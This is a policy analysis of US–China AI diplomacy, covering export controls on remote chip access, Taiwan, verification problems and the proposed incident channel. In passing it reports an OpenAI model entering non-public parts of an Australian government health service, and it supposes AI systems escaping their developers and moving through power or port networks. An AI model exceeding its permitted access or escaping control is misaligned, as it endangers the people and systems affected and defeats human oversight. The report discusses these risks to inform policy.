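Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, set out to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

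Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

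Suppose a Norwegian data centre operator buys H200s to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The chips total about 15.8 million units, so the supplier needs a licence. If the developer rents only 500, the supplier doesn't need one, unless the operator provides another 500 at a second site and runs the two sites as one system. An operator that starts with Norwegian customers and later switches to Chinese ones needs a licence when it switches. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products to show online shoppers.

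The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks they are more likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files reports. BIS also threatens consequences, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will judge these applications case by case, so Washington can be generous or strict without rewriting the rule. That may help it bargain, but each refusal could start a new dispute.

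Beijing protested on 17 November, hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of acting against the two sides' common understandings and promised "necessary steps" in response. The commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

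Neither ministry mentioned the AI talks, and the Shenzhen understanding on human control followed within days. But much of the rule's effect will come later, when Chinese companies begin to lose computing power they already rent. Beijing's reaction in November may therefore be a poor predictor of its reaction in February.

The same institutions also handle both the AI talks and other disputes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side in the AI talks. China's commerce ministry both threatened countermeasures and announced the first AI dialogue.

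BIS justified the rule by arguing that advanced AI could help China develop weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyber-espionage. Washington is therefore asking Beijing to discuss the dangers of AI while citing those dangers as a reason to keep Chinese firms from training advanced models. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the safety talks have the same purpose.

### What Congress may add

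Congress wants to put tighter chip controls into law. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures on chips to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December with all three included, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

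*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the measures. The AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sold abroad. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop the November rule.

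These measures would change what Trump can offer Xi. He didn't need a vote in Congress to allow H200 sales, but if the bill passes, a promise of better chips would have to pass a review by legislators, much as SALT II needed the Senate's approval. This might help keep chips out of the AI talks, since Beijing has less reason to ask for them if the president can't deliver them. But Beijing would also have less reason to stay in the talks, and it could still punish Washington for a law that Trump had not wanted.

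Tighter AI export controls have support in both parties. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave three measures the last approval they needed, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the committee, backs all of them. In September, she and other Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure Trump over his dealings with Xi, who was then on his way to the White House, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

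Chance events, which diplomats cannot plan for, have also played a part. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the measures gained momentum after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed. American officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies having shared sensitive information.

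Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the bill on 9 December. According to Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. Congress including negative China-related content in defense policy bill* (2026), she told Washington to act on the leaders' consensus and promised to safeguard China's interests, but made no specific threat.

### Taiwan's factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and its largest manufacturer, TSMC, supplies Nvidia. A war over the island would therefore damage the AI industries of both the United States and China, which gives both a reason for caution. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) cites Bloomberg Economics' estimate that the most extreme conflict would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of world output. The reliance on Taiwanese chips also means that each side's plans for AI depend on who controls the island.

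The same article contains the most direct evidence so far that the dispute over Taiwan has affected the AI talks. It reports that Beijing is believed to have warned Washington in mid-September that it would call off Xi's visit if the United States approved the $14 billion arms package. The two governments announced the AI dialogue during that visit. If the report is accurate, Beijing made the summit, including its work on AI, depend on an arms sale. Washington may then have preserved the AI agreement by making a concession, since the package stayed on hold. But "is believed to" is weak evidence, and Washington gave a different reason for the hold.

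Taiwan's factories could also complicate the details of an agreement. The November rule makes it harder for manufacturers such as TSMC to show that a chip made for certain foreign designers is not meant for an AI data centre. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to count each other's chips, TSMC's sales records would be among the best evidence. Beijing would probably object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan's authorities as a party to it.

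### Copied models and open weights

In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying American models through distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Distillation means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, which costs much less than training it from scratch. The US government had made a similar accusation in April. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "baseless". Each accusation came shortly before a summit that still went ahead.

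Distillation could still hinder the exchange on testing that Bessent hopes for. To show that a safety test works, American experts might run it on an American model and share the answers, which someone copying the model would want. A few hundred answers would be of little use to them, but a serious joint test could involve many thousands. Copying is also hard to prove. A company that sends a model millions of questions may be distilling it or may have a lot of customers.

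Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't take it back if a terrorist starts to use it. That gives both governments a reason to discuss which models companies should release. But Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in August that China was winning the race in open-weight models. A limit on releases would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, and Beijing might see it as trade policy.

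The two governments may be closer on this than they look. Li (2026) reports in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that in July Beijing was weighing controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and chip designs, though it may want these controls for its own competitive reasons. But in November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed an export-control category for model weights. BIS had never enforced the category, which dated from President Biden's last days in office.

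### Hacking and private laboratories

American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks in the September talks, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. An American agency that found an AI system moving through a power company's network might not know whether a criminal or a Chinese spy had sent it, or whether it had escaped from a laboratory by accident. The Straits Times notes that if AI interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

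An incident channel would help but be awkward to use. If Washington asked Beijing about the intrusion, it would reveal that it had noticed and perhaps how. If Chinese spies were responsible, Beijing would have to lie or stay silent, and Washington would trust the next message less. Law enforcement could also disrupt the talks. The indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014 ended the Cyber Working Group, and an indictment for distillation could end the AI talks too.

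Much of the relevant knowledge belongs to private companies. American officials also intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. These laboratories compete for customers, and a warning about a weakness in one company's model would help its rivals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the need to restrict both companies and governments as one that AI would share with nuclear arms control, although governments owned the nuclear warheads and companies own the leading AI models.

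Companies can also influence the disputes around the talks. Faisal reports that in 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to keep an earlier chip measure out of the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the measure, says Nvidia spent $5 million opposing it. A firm with customers in both countries may prefer calm relations, while one that fears Chinese competition may welcome a dispute.

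### Why inspection is so hard

Rival states often spend a great deal on arms to reach an outcome they could have negotiated for less. Yet arms control is very rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of monitoring. Each state has to reveal enough about its weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security.

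An agreement that depends on monitoring is possible only if each state can safely allow enough openness to satisfy the other. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree to ban all nuclear tests because the fewest inspections that would satisfy Washington were more than Moscow would allow. They could agree once they left underground tests out of the ban, because each side could detect the remaining kinds of test from outside and so required less openness from its rival.

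Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how a technology's civilian uses affect the same problem. They note that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so this alone can't explain why states can control some weapons and not others. They argue that control depends on whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises c. If the technology is widespread, inspectors will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement, which lowers s. Control is easiest when the military version is distinctive and rare. When the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which cooperation fails.

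The United States and China could promise that no company in either country will train a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. To check China's compliance, Washington would need to know where China's large data centres are, how many chips they hold and what those chips are doing. The locations would also help American commanders choose targets. The chip count would show how well China is learning to make its own chips and how many American chips smugglers have brought in, which Washington wants to know for its export controls.

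Finding out what the chips are doing is harder still. The same chips can be used to train a new model one week and run a customer service chatbot the next, and a data centre may serve a bank and a military laboratory at once. Inspectors would need detailed records of the work, which could expose trade secrets and military projects. American companies would also worry about exposing their secrets to Chinese inspectors, and the accusations of distillation would add to that worry.

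A promise about computing power therefore scores badly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, and promises about software score worse, because software has no physical form to inspect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the problem with the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and predicts that military AI will be harder to verify. The largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites, however, which favours a limit on computing power. Satellite images can't show which model a company is training, but they can show whether a country has a site big enough to break the limit.

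### Dangers that threaten both sides

The case for separating AI from other disputes begins with dangers that both states face however bad their relations are. An AI system that escaped its developers in Shanghai could break into computers in Ohio, and a pathogen that a terrorist designed with the help of either country's model would spread in both. Each government therefore has a reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful, even if it wants them to be less successful.

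Many useful promises also need no inspection. A government that lets an unreliable AI system launch nuclear weapons endangers itself first, so it has a reason to keep humans in charge whatever the other side does. A warning about an accident can be useful even if nobody has counted the sender's chips. Coe and Vaynman's argument applies much less to such promises, because it concerns agreements that states have to monitor. Promising to keep humans in charge or to warn of accidents also doesn't reduce any company's sales.

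These replies leave out the hardest subject, limits on what AI can do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the work of Coe, Vaynman and Volpe to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But it argues that states could still limit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the race to build it may be a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

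A simple example shows why that could make inspection easier. Suppose each government gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A government that holds back while the other races gets 0, and one that races alone gets w. If the other side holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth wp + (1 − p).

| What racing alone is worth (w) | Why it might be worth this | How likely the other side must be to hold back |
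|---|---|---|
| 1 | The winner would probably lose control of its AI | More than 25 per cent |
| 3 | The winner gains an advantage but runs serious risks | More than 50 per cent |
| 6 | The winner gains lasting dominance | No probability is high enough |

In the top row, a government needs only rough evidence that its rival is complying, enough to raise p above a quarter. So c is low, and an agreement might work without either side revealing more than it safely can. The bottom row is close to the objection in a War on the Rocks article, which points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and that a race which might give the winner a durable monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

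The disagreement is therefore largely about what leaders think they would win. Both governments now act as if they would win a lot. Trump resisted new guardrails in September to protect America's lead, and Beijing objects to anything that slows its companies down. A serious accident could change those beliefs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* similarly suggested in 2023 that states would accept less of a burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons because AI was a lower priority for them, but that this might change as the dangers became more pressing.

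### How closely each item depends on chips

The claim that AI can't be separated from the wider rivalry is much stronger for some subjects than for others. The table lists the subjects by how closely they are linked to the chip dispute, from loosest to closest.

| Possible subject | Link with the chip dispute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons | Very loose | Nobody has to count chips or give up a sale |
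| A bare warning of an AI accident | Loose | The sender need not say what hardware the system used |
| Human approval of major cyberattacks | Loose | Chips hardly matter, though secrecy about hacking does |
| Action against criminals and terrorists | Moderate | Companies would have to share information with competitors |
| Limits on releasing open-weight models | Moderate | The cost would fall mainly on Chinese companies |
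| Exchanging safety tests | Moderate | Results could reveal how capable a model is or help somebody copy it |
| A full explanation of an accident | Close | It could expose smuggled chips or unlicensed access to them |
| Limits on computing power used in training | Very close | The two sides would be bargaining over the thing Washington restricts |

Limits on computing power come last because even an equal limit would reopen the dispute over chips. If the limit were higher than Chinese companies could reach, only American companies would have to hold back, and Beijing could still ask Washington for enough chips to catch up. If it were low enough to restrict both countries' companies, Washington would give up an advantage it has used export controls to protect.

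Export controls could discourage governments from sharing details that might help contain an AI system. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of a system running in Thailand on 1,000 H200 chips, without the licence that the November rule requires. A bare warning would tell the Americans how to recognise the system. A full report would also tell them where it was running, which their engineers might need to know to shut it down. But BIS could use that report to punish the data centre's operator, so the company would have a reason to hide the location from the Chinese government, which would itself have a reason to withhold it from the US.

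Even if AI talks are only loosely linked to chips, a government can still stop them to punish the other side for something else, as Beijing did with the climate talks.

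## The US–China AI talks from 2023 to 2026

The United States and China first promised talks on AI in November 2023. Since then, the two governments have held only two sessions that either has publicly called a dialogue on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026, though neither has announced a suspension of the talks. The two countries' leaders did more on AI at their summits, where it was one subject among many.

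### California and Geneva

Xi and Biden promised the talks on 15 November 2023, when they met near San Francisco. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls a month earlier, but relations were otherwise recovering. The promise was part of that recovery, so it is weak evidence of how the talks would fare in a dispute.

The first session, which took six months to arrange, was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. They discussed the risks of AI and how the world should govern it, according to China Central Television's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

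American officials said before the talks that US technology controls were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese delegation complained about them. China's foreign ministry later said it had taken a "stern position" on American restrictions. The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second session.

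That same day Biden raised tariffs on about $18 billion of Chinese goods, taking the rate on electric cars to 100 per cent. Newspapers had been predicting the increase for days. A week earlier Washington had withdrawn licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, and Beijing was already refusing a second round of nuclear consultations.

The Chinese delegation chose to attend the Geneva talks, and there is no sign that Washington held anything back to get it there. The talks therefore pass the meetings test. Beijing also gave up little by attending, and it got to complain about the chip controls to a White House official who had worked on them. In the nuclear consultations, by contrast, it mainly faced American questions about its warheads.

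### The Lima statement

Xi and Biden met for the last time in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments said afterwards that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

Tensions over Taiwan had worsened since the Geneva talks. In July Beijing halted nuclear consultations, citing US arms sales to the island. In mid-October Chinese forces held a large exercise around Taiwan, and later that month Washington approved further sales of air-defence missiles and radars worth almost $2 billion. Despite these disputes, Beijing agreed a sentence about nuclear weapons with the US president while still refusing to discuss them with US arms-control officials.

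The Lima statement required very little of either government. A government that already leaves launch decisions to humans gives up nothing by confirming it, and the statement came with no inspections, definitions or follow-up meeting. Beijing seems to have used its grievance over Taiwan as a reason to refuse a kind of meeting that Washington wanted, but not to refuse all discussion of the subject.

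The Lima meeting still passes the strongest of the three tests, since the two sides reached a new agreement during a worsening dispute and neither visibly gave way. It is the best evidence so far that AI talks can be kept apart from other disputes, though the agreement required almost no sacrifice from either government.

The statement also outlasted the next dispute. In early December Washington tightened its chip controls again, and a day later Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. Neither government withdrew what it had said in Lima, and China Central Television was still listing it among the two countries' agreements in October 2026. Nobody outside their nuclear commands can check whether they have kept to it.

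### Why nothing happened in 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and no official AI session followed that year. Neither government has explained the gap.

The tariff conflict was probably not the main thing keeping officials from discussing AI, because the AI talks did not resume when it eased. By April American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods had reached 125 per cent. In May the two sides agreed a truce, and they then met regularly about trade. In October Trump and Xi met in South Korea and settled on a one-year truce, but they took another six months to agree to hold AI talks.

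The change of president explains more. On his first day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The political appointees who had run the Geneva session left with Biden, and the new administration showed little interest in another one.

The lapse had begun under Biden, however. Eight months passed between Geneva and Trump's inauguration without a second session. Geneva had produced no standing body and no schedule, so in 2025 the talks could end without anyone deciding to end them, because nobody had arranged the next meeting. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, had a yearly review, and even postponing it took an argument among senior officials.

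The gap in the talks probably came mainly from lack of interest in Washington, and less from the tariffs, which took up both leaderships' attention in the spring. It is poor evidence that the two governments linked AI talks to their other disputes, because neither is known to have made the talks conditional on anything. It more strongly suggests that talks lapse easily when no dates are set.

It is less clear why interest returned. The accidents that made news in the summer of 2026 cannot explain it, because the leaders had already agreed in May to restart the talks. But the accidents may explain why the American side cared so much about an incident channel by September.

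### New York and Washington, September 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, despite the sanctions and criminal charges of the preceding weeks. Officials did not hold the talks until four months later.

Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters that the talks had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), and Berkowitz reported that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the trade consultations and then gives AI only one sentence.

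Four days later China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations. That description allows for the earlier AI talks in Geneva, but many accounts left out "under the trade consultations" and reported New York as the first AI dialogue of any kind.

Trump publicly rejected AI rules that same week. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's speeches with his officials' diplomacy. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent had already proposed a way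 for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Trump can accept a warning line even though he dislikes limits, because the line doesn't restrict what any company may build. His dislike of limits also suggests that the talks may not go as far as such restrictions while he is in office.

Each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. The table compares the two, using the wording of Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026) and of the American fact sheet as Berkowitz reported it. The last row adds what people on each side later said they expected to discuss.

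| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Expected agenda | Testing models before release, human authority, incident alerts | Grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, a voice for more countries |

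The White House added that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese bulletin does not mention this agreement and uses "AI". On 29 September, Trump ordered American agencies to use the new name, according to China Central Television. The difference is harmless if the two terms mean the same thing, but a government could use it to avoid reporting an incident. For example, the chatbot's false report about the cargo ship was plainly an AI incident, but an official could plausibly argue that it had nothing to do with super intelligence.

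Neither version defines an incident. The Chinese explanation is that the negotiators ran out of time. A Chinese official involved in the talks said that both sides had left the specifics for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. According to the post, the two sides still had to settle which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't report. The last item implies some penalty for not reporting, which would make the channel much more than a telephone line.

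### The session due in November

There is no public evidence that the November session took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, a caption in Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November.

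The two sides may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November as the promised session. Bessent had told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. On a generous reading, a conversation between the presidents would satisfy the American promise of a meeting "by" November, but it is very unlikely to have settled reporting deadlines. The session may also have been delayed, possibly because of the new chip rule, full schedules or both.

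This matters more than a missed meeting usually would because the November session was the first AI commitment between the two governments with a set date. All their earlier commitments were either to talk at some unspecified time or to continue what they were probably already doing.

### Whether the channel works

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said in a China Central Television broadcast published on 5 October that he understood the channel was already running. Five weeks later, Bessent said the two governments were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent is the better authority because he negotiated the channel, but both men could be right if officials have exchanged contact details and agreed on nothing else.

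By mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if Beijing received a warning that an American model was running out of control in a Chinese port's computers, Chinese officials with no agreed procedure would have to guess whether the warning was sincere or meant to disguise a deliberate attack.

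Another difficulty is that a government cannot pass on a warning it hasn't received. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. According to China Central Television, the company noticed only when it reviewed its records in August, and it told the Australians on 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning for at least two months. A reporting deadline would also be of little use until the two sides agreed whether to count from the incident or from its discovery.

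Australia is an American ally, and the incident ended in a public apology. American officials would find it much harder to send Beijing the same message.

### Bessent's agreement in Shenzhen

In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements.

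Bessent described its scope in two ways in the same interview, according to AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming drone without human approval would break the first version but probably not the second. Many armed forces want such automatic defences because a human would react too slowly.

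Neither government appears to have put this agreement in writing. Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen went no further than the broader phrase about human control that he had used in September, so they neither confirm nor contradict Bessent's account.

The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker evidence than the Lima statement, although it covers much more. Both governments put the Lima statement in writing, but the Shenzhen understanding rests on the word of an American official, Bessent, who had just presented it as a success. Beijing could later deny it without contradicting anything it has published. The understanding passes the new-agreements test only if Bessent's account is accurate, so the result of that test is better left open.

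In the interview, Bessent, who leads the AI talks, also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that hackers were using them. He argued that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead. He saw no conflict between that and the agreement, and there may be none, but Beijing would hear both messages from the same official.

### The arms package and the September summit

The arms package for Taiwan has awaited Trump's approval throughout the 2026 talks. In early June, three weeks after the Beijing summit, reporters asked him whether he had decided. "We're looking at that," he replied, according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). In August the senior Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon and said that ties with Beijing would not affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump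 to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). Trump did not send it soon, which leaves McCaul's claim about Beijing in doubt.

*Arms, chips and communiqués* reports that in mid-September Beijing warned it would cancel Xi's visit if Washington approved the $14bn arms package for Taiwan. The visit went ahead, and the package remained unapproved. ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reports that the package was still on hold on 29 September, although Taiwan's defence minister insisted that day that American arms sales had not changed. It was still on hold on 22 October, when eNCA published *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), and in early November. No later report of an approval has emerged.

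The evidence for the warning remains thin, since no named official appears to have confirmed it. The timing fits, but the package had already been stuck for eight months, so the warning could at most have prolonged a delay that began for other reasons.

Trump did not approve the package in October, after the September visit, which suggests that protecting that visit was not his only reason for holding it back. By then the Shenzhen meeting was a few weeks away, and a fourth meeting was planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Approving the package at any point since September would have meant angering Xi shortly before a meeting. The administration says it needs the munitions for the Iran war, which would produce the same delay. The two explanations will be easier to tell apart after Miami, the last of the year's planned summits. If Trump then approves the package quickly, diplomacy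 was probably the reason for the wait.

Carrying out the threat would also have had drawbacks for Beijing. Xi went home with a new trade arrangement and a state visit, and looser chip controls were among his main requests, according to Roytburg. If the threat was a bluff, Washington might have called it.

An earlier arms sale to Taiwan suggests that approving another need not end high-level contact between Washington and Beijing. In December 2025 the administration notified Congress of about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan. Beijing imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held large exercises around the island, but Xi still received Trump five months later. There were no AI talks for Beijing to stop at the time, so the episode is not direct evidence of how a sale would affect them.

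At the White House in September, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue, then asked him to handle Taiwan carefully so as to lay a solid foundation for "strategic cooperation", according to Xinhua's account in Chinese. Xi did not make the AI dialogue depend on Trump's handling of Taiwan. But if cooperation rests on careful handling of Taiwan, Chinese officials could cite a dispute over Taiwan to justify stopping the AI talks.

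### The three tests, episode by episode

| Episode | Disputes at the time | Meetings | Existing duties | New agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Chips; otherwise a thaw | Leaders met | None yet | A promise to talk |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tariffs, Huawei, Taiwan arms | Passed | Kept the promise to talk | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Larger Taiwan arms sales | Leaders met; no AI session | Nothing to observe | Passed, at little cost |
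| 2025 | Tariffs above 100 per cent, then a truce | No AI session | Nothing with a date | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Sanctions and copied models; arms package on hold | Leaders met | Lima statement still standing | A promise to talk |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Copied models; arms package on hold | Passed | Kept the May promise | A dialogue and a channel, without details |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | New chip rule; arms package on hold | Leaders met; no AI session announced | November session unconfirmed | Claimed by Bessent alone |

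The duties column is the emptiest because the two governments have taken on so few duties toward each other. They have kept two vague promises to hold talks. The one promise with a date is unconfirmed, and the incident channel has no known rules that either side could break.

The AI talks seem to have been partly insulated from the dispute over chips. Washington tightened its chip controls before the California summit, between the Lima meeting and Trump's return, and again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese officials complained, but Beijing did not call off any AI meeting over these moves. It helped that the two sides did not use the AI talks to bargain over chips in either 2024 or 2026.

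Beijing accepted AI talks and an AI statement in 2024 while Washington was approving arms sales to Taiwan worth hundreds of millions and then almost two billion dollars. That counts in favour of the view that AI talks can be kept apart from the dispute over Taiwan, although the meetings were few and the commitments small. The 2026 talks cover more, but Washington has approved no comparable arms sales during them. If the hold on the arms package is a concession to Beijing, the concession is preserving the new dialogue. If the munitions shortage explains the hold, the dispute over Taiwan has not tested the dialogue. Neither explanation supports Bessent's confidence, and the second seems safer because it doesn't depend on an unconfirmed warning.

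### AI talks in the hands of trade officials

In 2024 the National Security Council and the Chinese foreign ministry ran the AI talks. In 2026 the Treasury and a vice-premier responsible for trade took them over. It is unclear how firmly the talks belong to the trade consultations. According to Global Times, the commerce ministry promised close communication with Washington on "follow-up work" under the trade mechanism, but its spokesman had mostly discussed tariffs and may not have meant AI specifically. The leaders then announced a dialogue with its own name but did not say who would run it.

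The move brought more senior officials into the talks. Yang Tao headed a department in a ministry, while He Lifeng can speak for the Chinese leadership on economic policy and Bessent has direct access to the president. Bessent and He Lifeng also meet often. New York was the eighth round of trade consultations, so the AI talks there, unlike those in Geneva, were part of a series that both governments wanted to continue.

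Pairing the AI talks with trade talks may also protect them from disputes over Taiwan. When Beijing punished Washington over Taiwan in 2008 and 2022, it cut military, climate and police contacts but kept economic ones. If Trump approves the arms package, Beijing may therefore be less likely to suspend the AI talks if they are held alongside talks on tariff cuts than alongside nuclear consultations. In the terms of the earlier model, the trade talks have more enforcing power than they need, and the excess can support the AI talks.

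Problems in the trade talks also affect the AI talks. The two governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, but left Shenzhen without finalising them. The wider tariff truce also appears to depend on the meeting in Miami. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He will spend their next meeting on tariffs and may not discuss AI. AI already came second to trade in September, when the negotiators had too little time for the details.

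Trade officials may also be the wrong people for some of the work. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested in EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. A treasury or commerce ministry is not the obvious body to decide which information qualifies. The September agreements also included faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A failure in a military AI system could therefore fall to the officers on that separate line, the people on the AI channel or both, and in a crisis each group might assume that the other had made contact.

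Moving the dialogue to trade officials probably helps it on balance. The two countries have had severe tariff fights, but in 2025 they resumed talks within weeks because both needed a settlement. By contrast, the nuclear consultations that Beijing halted in 2024 had not resumed when Biden left office. Putting the incident channel under trade officials is harder to defend, because a warning about an escaped model, unlike the dialogue, can't wait until tariff talks are finished.

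## Proposals for protecting the talks and the case against them

Taking AI away from the trade officials would be the most obvious change, but few people, if any, have publicly proposed it. The closest proposal covers only the incident channel. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. China's foreign ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts more than civilian ones.

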